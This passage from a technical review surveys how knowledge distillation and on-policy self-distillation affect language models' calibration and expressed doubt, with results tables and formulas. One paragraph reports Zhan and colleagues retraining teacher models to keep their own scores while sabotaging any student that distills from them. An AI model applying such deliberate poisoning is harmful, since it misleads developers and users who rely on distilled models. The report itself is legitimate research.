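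Earlier results at least partly support the first possibility. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the one-line instruction led Llama 2 to decline 54 percent of the questions it didn't know. It still answered 37 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with the 45 percent it knew. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt (a standing instruction) describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often where they should, with little increase in needless abstentions.

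## Copying a teacher's probabilities instead of its answers

ChatGPT's and R1's students were trained only on their teachers' text. A developer who can run the teacher can also train a student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to answers it didn't give. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described this form of distillation in 2015 and called the information in those smaller probabilities "dark knowledge". The probabilities show when two answers were nearly tied, so a student that copies them might also learn when to be unsure.

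### What the extra numbers contain

Suppose a teacher looks at a photo and gives "dog" a probability of 0.60, "wolf" 0.35 and "cat" 0.05. Its answer is "dog". One student gives the same three probabilities, while another gives "dog" 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If training uses only the answer, the loss is −log of the probability of "dog", which is 0.51 for the first student and 0.11 for the second. This loss favors the student that is surer than its teacher. Distillation on probabilities usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

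Σ p · log(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the answers. The divergence is 0 for the first student and 0.44 for the second.

Developers often flatten the teacher's and student's probabilities during training. A network computes a score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T, the temperature, is normally 1. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, so the less likely answers count for more.

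The teacher's 0.60 describes its own chance of being right, and a student with poorer vision may do worse. But the student's probabilities can still match its own accuracy, because of the averaging formula from the first section. Suppose the student can't distinguish two equally common kinds of photo. For one kind the teacher gives "dog" 0.95 and "wolf" 0.05, and for the other it gives the reverse. The student's loss is lowest when it gives each animal 0.50, which is how often either answer would be right. The student therefore learns to be unsure about these photos, even though the teacher was sure about both kinds.

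Copying a written statement of confidence doesn't have this effect. If the teacher wrote "I'm 95 percent sure it's a dog" about one kind of photo and "I'm 95 percent sure it's a wolf" about the other, the student would claim to be 95 percent sure every time and be right half the time. Copying probabilities can therefore give a student a sense of the limits of its own competence, even if the teacher never expressed those limits. This works only if the teacher's probabilities are calibrated and the student learns averages that hold for new inputs instead of memorizing the training examples.

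### Image classifiers that inherit a bias

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier, the student, on the probabilities of four larger ones. The figures below are for ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The student's loss did not include the correct labels. Confidence is the average probability of the top choice, and the excess is confidence minus accuracy.

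| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Teacher's excess (points) | Student's accuracy (%) | Student's excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2 | −0.3 | 82.8 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5 | 1.2 | 82.8 | 4.7 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6 | 6.2 | 82.0 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0 | −2.9 | 79.6 | −3.1 |

Of the last two teachers, one was overconfident and the other underconfident. Both were only slightly more accurate than their students, who picked up their biases almost unchanged. The first two teachers were well calibrated and about 9 points more accurate than their students. Those students were less confident than their teachers, as expected from the averaging argument, but their confidence didn't drop as much as their accuracy, so they were overconfident. With ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, the student's accuracy was 9.3 points lower than the teacher's, but its confidence was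 only 5.5 points lower.

Even so, copying probabilities worked much better than training on correct labels. A student trained on labels was right 81 percent of the time but had an average confidence of 95 percent, so it was overconfident by 14 points.

Medina and colleagues' main method also blends pairs of training pictures and uses the teacher's probabilities for the blend. This raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Large's student to 86.3 percent and cut its excess to 1.2 points. On ImageNet, a larger collection, they added a small contribution from the correct labels, and the students' calibration followed their teachers' less closely. The three better teachers had ECEs of 0.050 to 0.080, and their students' were slightly lower, at 0.038 to 0.046. The best-calibrated student came from the worst-calibrated of these three teachers. ConvNeXt-Tiny's student was more accurate than its teacher (69.5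 against 65.9 percent) but had a higher ECE (0.194 against 0.152).

### A teacher that was 30 points too confident

Language models that choose among lettered options can be much worse calibrated than these classifiers. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The student, an 86-million-parameter model, learned from both the teacher's probabilities for the five letters and the correct answers.

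Brown and Russell suspected that the teacher's internal activity held better information than its output. They trained a probe (a small neural network) to predict the correct answer from activity in all 28 of the teacher's layers. They then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

| Source of the probabilities | Source's confidence (%) | Source's accuracy (%) | Student's confidence (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
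|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 74.5 | 44.7 | 48 | 26.6 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 | 35.5 | 29.4 |

The teacher was overconfident by about 30 points, and its student by 21. The probe was overconfident by about 2 points, and its student by 6. As with ConvNeXt-Large, a well-calibrated source produced a student that was less accurate than the source and somewhat overconfident.

The probe was trained on the correct answers, so its good calibration doesn't show that the teacher had a hidden sense of its limits. The students learned very little algebra. Guessing would score 20 percent, and a student trained only on the correct answers scored 29.3 percent, almost the same as the student trained on the probe's output. Training on that output made the student's average confidence more realistic, but an average doesn't show whether the student was less confident in its wrong answers than in its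 right ones.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, did test that. Their models sorted messages from bank customers into 77 kinds of request. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes a teacher's probabilities into sharp peaks, so the student learns little more from them than from the answer alone. Their method fine-tunes the teacher to spread its probability more widely on messages it gets wrong or is unsure about. If the teacher's top choice is still wrong, the method then moves some probability to the correct request.

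Suppose the teacher gives a wrong request a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.30. The method shifts probability from the wrong request to the right one. The amount is the smaller of half the wrong request's probability (0.30) and 0.7 times the difference between the two (0.21). The wrong request falls to 0.39 and the right one rises to 0.51, so the student still learns that the two are easy to confuse.

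After ordinary distillation, the student gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent with the new method. The softened teacher was slightly less accurate than the original, but its students were more accurate. With the new method, the student was also better at telling bank messages from those in an unrelated collection. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the bank messages, it wrongly accepted 24 percent of the others, compared with 30 percent for the next best method. Both corrections target the teacher's mistakes, but they probably helped the student because many of the same messages are hard for both models.

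### Learning from one sampled answer

A language model can answer an open question in countless ways, so developers can't copy its probability for every possible answer. They usually sample one answer and train the student on that. Enough samples would preserve the teacher's probabilities, because out of 100 answers about the photo, about 60 would be "dog" and 35 would be "wolf". But if the training data contain only one answer, that answer appears 100 percent of the time, and a student that memorizes it becomes more confident than its teacher.

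Cui and Pei (2026) observed this effect in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, using GPT-2 as the teacher, a smaller version of it as the student, and biomedical questions. Training the student to copy one answer per question made it overconfident, in that its answers varied less than the teacher's.

Using five answers per question slightly improved the match between the teacher's variation and the student's, raising R² from 0.071 to 0.138, where 1 would be a perfect match. A method that also weighted the two models' answers by their consistency reached 0.152, about the same as direct fine-tuning without distillation (0.151). The effect also depends on the setup, since students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's when Cui and Pei gave 20 students identical answers and starting points.

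A student can learn a teacher's uncertainty from its answers alone if there are many similar inputs. In five simple classification tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, Cui and Pei trained students only on the teacher's top choice. The students' probabilities were about as spread out as the teacher's. A likely reason is that the teacher labels some smudged digits as 4 and similar ones as 9, so the student learns that both are possible. Questions about obscure facts don't have similar examples for the student to learn from in this way.

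Another approach lets the student write its own solutions and uses the teacher's probabilities to score each word. As in DAgger, the student gets guidance in situations it actually reaches. But the teacher's probabilities measure how likely the teacher would be to write the text, not whether the text is correct. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.7B student and an 8B teacher from the Qwen 3 family. On 36 to 39 percent of mathematics questions, the training loss favored a wrong solution over a right one. On a test of specialist knowledge, it did so for 60 percent of questions, and for 66 percent when the teacher had 32B parameters.

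Zhan and colleagues also retrained teachers to keep their own scores but make any student that learned from them perform badly. One 4B student's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 69 to 28 percent, while its teacher scored 79 percent. The students often gave fluent but false answers. The researchers suggest that reward-based training had taught the teachers to guess and that distillation passed on this overconfidence. But they did not measure the students' confidence, and teachers designed to mislead are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

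Some of these students reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changed to a wrong one. They had learned to recheck their work but not when to stop. When the researchers gave the teachers the same text to continue, the teachers kept the right answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

### When supervised fine-tuning improves calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration, even though copying often produces overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same questions from seven tests. "Ranking" is again how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

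| Training | ECE | Ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.163 | 80.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 80.9 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.117 | 78.5 |

Confidence here is computed from the model's probabilities, not stated by the model in words. In tasks with a fixed set of labels, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, the model answers and then gets a second prompt asking whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

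The training labels explain the good result. Tasks with fixed labels used the correct ones. For open questions, Xie and colleagues sampled the model's own answers and trained it to classify each as right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning calibrates a model to the frequencies in its labels, and these labels recorded the truth and the model's own successes and failures, not an expert's confidence. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Schulman's argument, which concerns answers based on someone else's knowledge.

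Reinforcement learning used the same questions, but gave 1 point for a correct "Yes" or "No" and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the model says "Yes" with probability q. Its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The supervised loss, −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.7. This reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" to 1 whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and to 0 otherwise.

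The TriviaQA results show this jump. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After reinforcement learning, one group was 44 percent correct with an average confidence of 1 percent, while the next was 67 percent correct with an average confidence of 96 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding groups were 44 percent correct with an average confidence of 46 percent, and 64 percent correct with an average confidence of 64 percent.

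This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' success in teaching abstention through rewards, because their scoring had a threshold built in. But the resulting probabilities may be of little use at a different threshold. Xie and colleagues tested this by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence was too low. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25 to 31 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, it rose from 2 to 84 percent. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58 percent of the questions and got 95 percent of the improvement it would have gained by doing so for all of them.

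The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning damaged a well-calibrated model. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, and more of it slightly lowered the ECE because accuracy rose. The model also trained on questions from the same seven tests, so its calibration on other kinds of questions may be worse.

### Why a teacher's confidence misleads an agent

Agents, which act over many steps, add another problem, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls the calibration-transfer gap. Suppose a developer uses records of a teacher's runs to fit an estimator that takes an agent's history, meaning everything it has done and seen so far, and predicts its chance of finishing the task. If the developer then applies the estimator to a student, it predicts how often the teacher would succeed from the student's position. Its average error is the average of

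(teacher's chance of success from this history) − (student's chance of success from this history)

over the histories that the student produces.

For example, suppose that some histories are flawed by an earlier mistake. The teacher finishes 95 percent of tasks from clean histories and 60 percent from flawed ones, while the student finishes 85 and 20 percent. One in ten of the teacher's histories is flawed, but half of the student's are. On the teacher's runs, the estimator predicts an average of 91.5 percent, which is correct. On the student's runs it predicts 77.5 percent, but the student finishes only 52.5 percent. The estimator lowers its prediction after a mistake, but only to the teacher's 60 percent, and the student recovers less often than the teacher. If the student's histories were flawed only as often as the teacher's, the average error would be 13 points instead of 25, because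 the estimate is 10 points too high on clean histories and 40 points too high on flawed ones.

An estimator that is calibrated at every step may not predict whether the whole task will succeed. Each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so errors tend to occur together. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step is right 90 percent of the time, and the estimator gives 90 percent confidence at each one. About 35 percent of runs will be free of errors if the errors are independent, but 90 percent will be if the errors all fall in the same tenth of runs.

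The review also reports experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, in which the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A developer who wants to reuse a teacher's estimator would therefore need to test it on the student's own runs, checking early and late steps separately. For single questions, Xiao and colleagues corrected most of a similar error with about 700 of the target model's own results, but for an agent each result can require a complete run.

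## Models taught by a copy of themselves that has seen the solution

A larger teacher model usually has more knowledge and better reasoning than its student, so when the student becomes overconfident, it is hard to say which difference caused it. On-policy self-distillation, a method that spread quickly in 2026, avoids most of this problem by using one model as both student and teacher. The model gets only a question when it acts as the student, but as the teacher it also gets privileged context, such as a worked solution, that it won't have when people use it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review by Robert and Qader, counts more than two hundred works in the field.

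Each round of training has three steps:

1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. The teacher reads the question, the solution and the student's answer. At every position in that answer, it computes its own probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences over all positions t:

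Σₜ D( P(next token | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁), Q(next token | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, c is the privileged context, y is the student's answer, P and Q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer.

The privileged context c is the hidden information h of the first section, and experimenters can add or remove it while keeping the model the same. Self-distillation is therefore the cleanest available test of whether a student copies confidence that only its teacher's information justified. The test is imperfect because the added context changes how the teacher behaves as well as what information it has (*Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

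### An average that never contains "wait"

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) proved a version of the averaging formula for this setting in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. With the divergence in its usual direction, the best student averages the teacher's probabilities over all the solutions the student can't rule out. That average is at least as spread out as the teacher's probabilities typically are, so the student should be less certain than the teacher.

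But a student can be uncertain without writing that it is. A teacher that has seen a solution almost never writes "wait", whichever solution it saw, so the student learns to avoid the word even when its own probabilities are evenly split. The student in the dark lava game stopped using the light switch for the same reason.

Robert and Qader describe this effect for single tokens, drawing on work by Shen and colleagues. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 10 percent and the teacher gives it 0.5 percent, the signal is log 0.05, or about −3, and training makes the word less likely. Tokens that the solution makes more likely get a positive signal.

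### From 182 words of doubt to nine

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less doubt a model expresses when it sees a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a 7B model distilled from R1 had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted the model's uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

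| What the model saw besides the problem | Right (%) | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

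Doubt words fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer, partly because the answers became much shorter, but their frequency relative to length also fell by two thirds. In the second row, the model saw a final write-up, which would normally include the answer, yet it expressed doubt almost as often as it did with no help. Having the answer therefore seems to matter less than having a full line of reasoning to follow.

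Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with the full solution in view or without it. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
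| 800 answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Robert and Qader warn against trusting small differences on such tests. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points, and changing the random seed can shift a score by as much as 15 points. But a drop of almost 35 points, along with large drops on three other tests, is too big to be due to chance.

Missing doubt may not have caused the whole drop. The answers written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the others, so they also left out most of the exploration that a model without the solution needs.

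Fine-tuning on finished answers is a simplified version of self-distillation. When Kim and colleagues ran the on-policy method on the same model and gave the teacher the full solution as context, accuracy fell by about 40 percent on AIME 2024 and 15 percent on AMC 2023. Reinforcement learning on the same problems slightly improved both scores. Accuracy fell less when the teacher saw only the final write-up. It fell more when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, probably because the teacher then grew more confident as the student did.

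### Penalizing the words directly

Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no informed teacher to test whether losing the doubt words can itself lower accuracy. Normally, this training makes the tokens in a correct answer more likely. But they gave each of the ten doubt words a score of −0.5 or lower wherever it appeared, even in a correct answer, so the model learned to avoid them.

The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, as they had after self-distillation, although the damage was smaller. Kim and colleagues suggest that their list missed other ways of expressing doubt. The result is good evidence that suppressing these words does harm. It doesn't show whether the harm came from expressing less doubt or from checking less, because "wait" and "check" often introduce an actual check, and a model that reasons by writing can hardly check its work without writing something.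 Penalizing ten neutral words equally often would show how much of the harm came from the penalty itself.

A model that writes one of these words, such as "wait", keeps working rather than deferring, and *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning models could express plenty of doubt and still give a definite answer. But a model that no longer detects problems in its own reasoning has lost one of the signals it could use to decide when to stop.

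### Why the same training helped in chemistry

In other cases, self-distillation made answers both shorter and better. Kim and colleagues examined results from SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which shows the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts or feedback such as an error message. On chemistry questions, SDPO improved accuracy faster than reinforcement learning did, and the model used fewer doubt words.

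The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions were of the same types. SDPO also did well on a programming set of 131 problems, all of which were used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used different problems.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. But SDPO hurt performance on new problems most when it had the fewest training problems, and even training on the full set slightly lowered the model's AIME 2024 score.

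This fits the account of hidden information. If every question belongs to one of six types, the student can learn the information that the solution gave the teacher, so the teacher's confidence is justified for the student too. Robert and Qader propose a general rule from robotics that privileged context helps only if the student can reconstruct it in use. In one of their examples, a car with only a camera learned to drive from a teacher that knew the exact layout of the road, because the camera images also showed that layout. The rule also suggests a danger, since a model that has stopped doubting its answers on six familiar types of question may be just as confident on a seventh.

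### The solution or the prompt around it

Seeing the solution may not be the main cause of these changes. Qwen3 models can answer with or without long "thinking" first, and the teacher and student may be in different modes. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with every combination of teacher and student modes in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, and showed every teacher the full solution.

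When a student in thinking mode learned from a teacher in non-thinking mode, its average accuracy on math tests fell from 53.5 to 36.6 percent and its answers became 26 percent shorter. When both were in thinking mode, accuracy fell only to 50.7 percent, and the answers became 18 percent longer.

Whether the teacher had thinking turned on also affected how often the student wrote "wait". Before training, a 4B model with thinking turned off used the word in 32 percent of its answers. After training, it did so in 47 percent with a thinking teacher and 18 percent with a non-thinking one, so a teacher that has seen the solution doesn't always suppress doubt. Taking the solution away from the thinking teacher lowered the student's accuracy only from 56.2 to 55.4 percent when the student was tested in thinking mode, so most of the benefit had come from copying the teacher's thinking mode.

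Li and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw. Across five models, students were 48.5 percent accurate when their teachers had seen a solution to an unrelated problem and 48.6 percent accurate when their teachers had seen the right one. Replacing correct answers with wrong ones also made little difference. A 1.7B student scored 39.9 percent when its teacher saw the right answers and 40.8 or 42.2 percent when its teacher saw wrong ones.

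Hossain and colleagues measured how much of the difference between teacher and student came from the solution. For a 1.7B model, the instruction to use thinking mode accounted for 55 percent, the text surrounding the solution for 15 percent, and the solution itself for 30 percent. For a 4B model, the solution accounted for only 17 percent.

These results weaken the claim that self-distillation isolates the effect of information, but they don't explain the fall in doubt words that Kim and colleagues measured. Their 7B student of R1 has no mode switch, so switching modes can't have caused the fall. The presence of a solution in the prompt can't explain it on its own either, because doubt stayed common when the model saw only the final write-up. Showing that model an unrelated solution with its reasoning would test whether the content or the style of the text removed the doubt.

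Robert and Qader review two further explanations for the loss of accuracy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues traced it to the choice of examples. A successful attempt chosen at random usually uses the student's most common method, so training with a teacher that sees this attempt strengthens that method, and rarer ones disappear. In their experiment, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher with the solution reaches fewer points where its reasoning could change direction, and that training with such a teacher harmed reasoning models but helped ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Both explanations are compatible with the loss of doubt, since a model that rarely writes "wait" or "alternatively" has fewer occasions to switch methods.

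### Copying only where the solution adds little

If the teacher's access to the solution causes the harm, copying the teacher only where the solution matters least should help. Hossain and colleagues looked for such places by cutting off a 1.7B student's answers partway and letting the model continue with or without the solution. When the original answer was wrong, the model reached the right answer in 77 percent of continuations with the solution and 37 percent without it. When the original answer was right, the figures were 99 and 95 percent.

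They therefore trained the student only on its successful attempts. This raised an 8B model's average accuracy on three competition tests by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the standard method. Training only on successes avoids teaching the student to imitate the teacher on problems that only the teacher can solve, but it also doesn't teach the student what to do with those problems.

Other remedies change what the teacher is given or how closely the student follows it. Robert and Qader's method, Purified OPSD, also gives a teacher the answer without the problem. The resulting signal must come from the answer alone, so the method removes it from the student's training, and the student keeps its expressions of uncertainty. Kara and Ersoy replaced the solution with a critique that rewrites only the student's incorrect steps. Their student scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher was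 given the solution, apparently because the critique didn't change the teacher's probabilities for the correct steps.

### Three propositions about confidence

Doubt words are an indirect sign of confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to end each answer with the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was right. They give three propositions to support their argument that self-distillation makes this number too high.

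Let X be the question, Z the privileged context, and R equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's chance of being right is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the teacher's is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

If Z affects the teacher's chance of being right, μ_T(X, Z), the student can't work out that chance from X alone. The guess with the smallest average squared error is μ(X), the student's own chance of success. Its error is the variance of μ_T(X, Z) given X, averaged over X.

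Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If Z helps predict the reasoning A, the teacher's probabilities are, on average, less spread out than those of A given X alone: H(A | X, Z) < H(A | X). Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the teacher therefore makes the student artificially confident.

If training uses only contexts that help the teacher, the average of μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X) is positive, so a student that learns the teacher's confidence will be overconfident on average.

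An example shows why the third proposition matters most. Suppose a student is right 60 percent of the time, and its teacher sees a note with each question. Half of the notes are useful and raise the teacher's chance of being right to 90 percent. The other half are misleading and lower it to 30 percent. The student can't tell which kind of note the teacher saw, so its best guess of the teacher's chance of being right is the average, 60 percent, which is also its own. The student is therefore well calibrated even though it lacks the notes. But if the researchers show the teacher only useful notes, as they do when every note is a correct solution, the average is 90 percent and the student learns to be 30 points too confident.

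The third proposition follows almost directly from its assumption that the contexts help. It also compares the teacher's confidence with the student's chance of success and does not account for how confident the student was before training. A student that starts out far too confident could become better calibrated by learning to match the teacher's confidence.

The entropy argument is less secure. The inequality compares the teacher with an average over contexts. Hossain and colleagues showed that the best student learns this average, so they drew the opposite conclusion from essentially the same inequality. The conclusions differ partly because of the direction of the divergence. Suppose the teacher splits its probability equally between tokens A and B when it sees one solution, and equally between B and C when it sees another. In the usual direction, the student learns the average, with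 25 percent on A, 50 on B and 25 on C. The reverse direction, which Zhang and colleagues used, heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to any token that either version of the teacher rules out. The student therefore puts all its probability on B, which makes it more certain than the teacher was with either solution.

The reverse direction can therefore produce false certainty, but it doesn't always do more harm than the usual one. Li and colleagues tried both directions on seven models. The usual direction gave higher accuracy for three of them, and the reverse gave higher accuracy for the other four.

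### Whether distillation made overconfidence worse

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods, SDPO and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using chemistry questions and tasks that require choosing the right software tool. In SDFT, the teacher sees a correct example answer. The table shows each figure before and after SDFT. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy. "Ranking" is how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike the ranking figures in earlier sections, it gives no credit for ties.

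| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 | 30.7 → 38.7 |
| Qwen3, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 39.6 → 8.5 |
| Olmo 3, chemistry | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 | 48.8 → 39.7 |
| Olmo 3, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 | 35.1 → 50.3 |

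Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the models were severely overconfident after distillation, but less so than before it. This contradicts their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank, though barely for Qwen3 on tool use. The ECE also fell in every row. SDPO narrowed all four gaps too, in one case from 58.7 to 12.9 points.

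Self-distillation was also not clearly worse than training without an informed teacher. In three of the four settings, the ECE was higher after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, than after SDPO.

The clearest harm is to ranking, which is how often a model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. After SDFT, Qwen3 did this on tool use only 8.5 percent of the time, down from 39.6 percent. Its average confidence was 99.6 percent, so most pairs must have been ties near 100 percent. A system that defers below some level of confidence can't use such scores to decide when to defer. Ranking also fell for Olmo 3 on chemistry, but it rose in the other two settings, and it rose in all four after SDPO. The tool-use accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests the test had only 68 questions, so the smaller differences there may be noise.

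The near-perfect confidence after SDFT may also have a simpler explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' example prompt, the correct answer given to the SDFT teacher ends with a confidence of 1.0. The teacher may state full confidence because it is copying that number, not because it has the answer. SDPO's teacher is given one of the model's own attempts, including the model's stated confidence, which is 0.8 in the printed example. This difference could explain why only SDFT damaged the ranking. Removing only the confidence number from the SDFT teacher's example would test this explanation.

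The claim that distillation worsens calibration has more support outside the training task. Models trained with SDFT on one task and tested on the other had a higher ECE than before training in all four cases. But three of the increases were about 0.01 or less, and only Olmo 3 on chemistry got much worse, with its ECE rising from 0.492 to 0.574.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 commercial and open models on the chemistry questions and found most of them overconfident, a pattern they call a "scaling law of miscalibration". DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 57 percent of the time with an average confidence of 100 percent. But Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, so large models can be well calibrated. Because the training of the commercial models is largely secret, the comparison can't show that self-distillation made any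 of them overconfident.

### Keeping the reasoning and replacing the confidence

Whatever the cause, the student needs a confidence figure based on its own performance. CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, supplies one as follows:

1. The student answers the question several times, usually eight, without seeing the solution.
2. A program checks the answers and computes the share that are right. If five of eight are right, the share is 0.625.
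3. The researchers write this number over the confidence in the student's answer, and over the confidence in the example that the teacher sees.
4. Training then proceeds as usual.

The confidence comes at the end of an answer, so changing it has almost no effect on what the student learns from the teacher's reasoning. The student copies how the teacher solves the problem but learns its confidence from how often its own answers are correct, as in the abstention datasets that Cheng and colleagues built from a model's own answers. When no program can check the student's answers, the method can instead count how many match the teacher's, which gave only slightly worse calibration.

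Eight attempts worked about as well as 32, but four or fewer left the model overconfident. With a single attempt, the target is always 0 or 1, so a model that states its confidence as a single number isn't trained to give values in between, such as 70 percent. Xie and colleagues got good calibration from such yes-or-no labels, but they read confidence from the model's probabilities rather than from a stated number.

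Adding CaOPD to SDFT lowered the ECE in all four settings, for example from 0.429 to 0.176 for Olmo 3 on chemistry. Ranking rose to between 55 and 60 percent in every setting, with Qwen3 on tool use rising from 8.5 to 55.5 percent. Accuracy improved or stayed within half a point. In one tool-use example, both versions of Qwen3 added unnecessary details to a request for a Bible verse and got the task wrong. The SDFT version stated a confidence of 1.00, and the CaOPD version stated 0.10.

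A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence in individual answers is poorly calibrated. For Qwen3 on tool use, average confidence was within a point of accuracy, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.228. The model was too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others, and these errors canceled out in the average.

### Calibration through rewards

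Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state its confidence accurately if the reward depends on the stated number. RLCR, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, (c − R)², where c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²,

which is lowest at c = 0.7. This reward therefore favors accurate confidence, unlike the yes-or-no reward in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, which pushed confidence to the extremes. A related method, CAR, uses a different penalty for the same purpose. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, with CaOPD added to SDPO.

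| Training | Chemistry: right (%) | Chemistry: ECE | Tool use: right (%) | Tool use: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers only | 74.5 | 0.169 | 65.7 | 0.304 |
| RLCR | 65.8 | 0.143 | 61.9 | 0.175 |
| CAR | 61.6 | 0.151 | 60.2 | 0.181 |
| SDPO | 80.6 | 0.157 | 66.2 | 0.298 |
| CaOPD | 80.3 | 0.141 | 70.9 | 0.133 |

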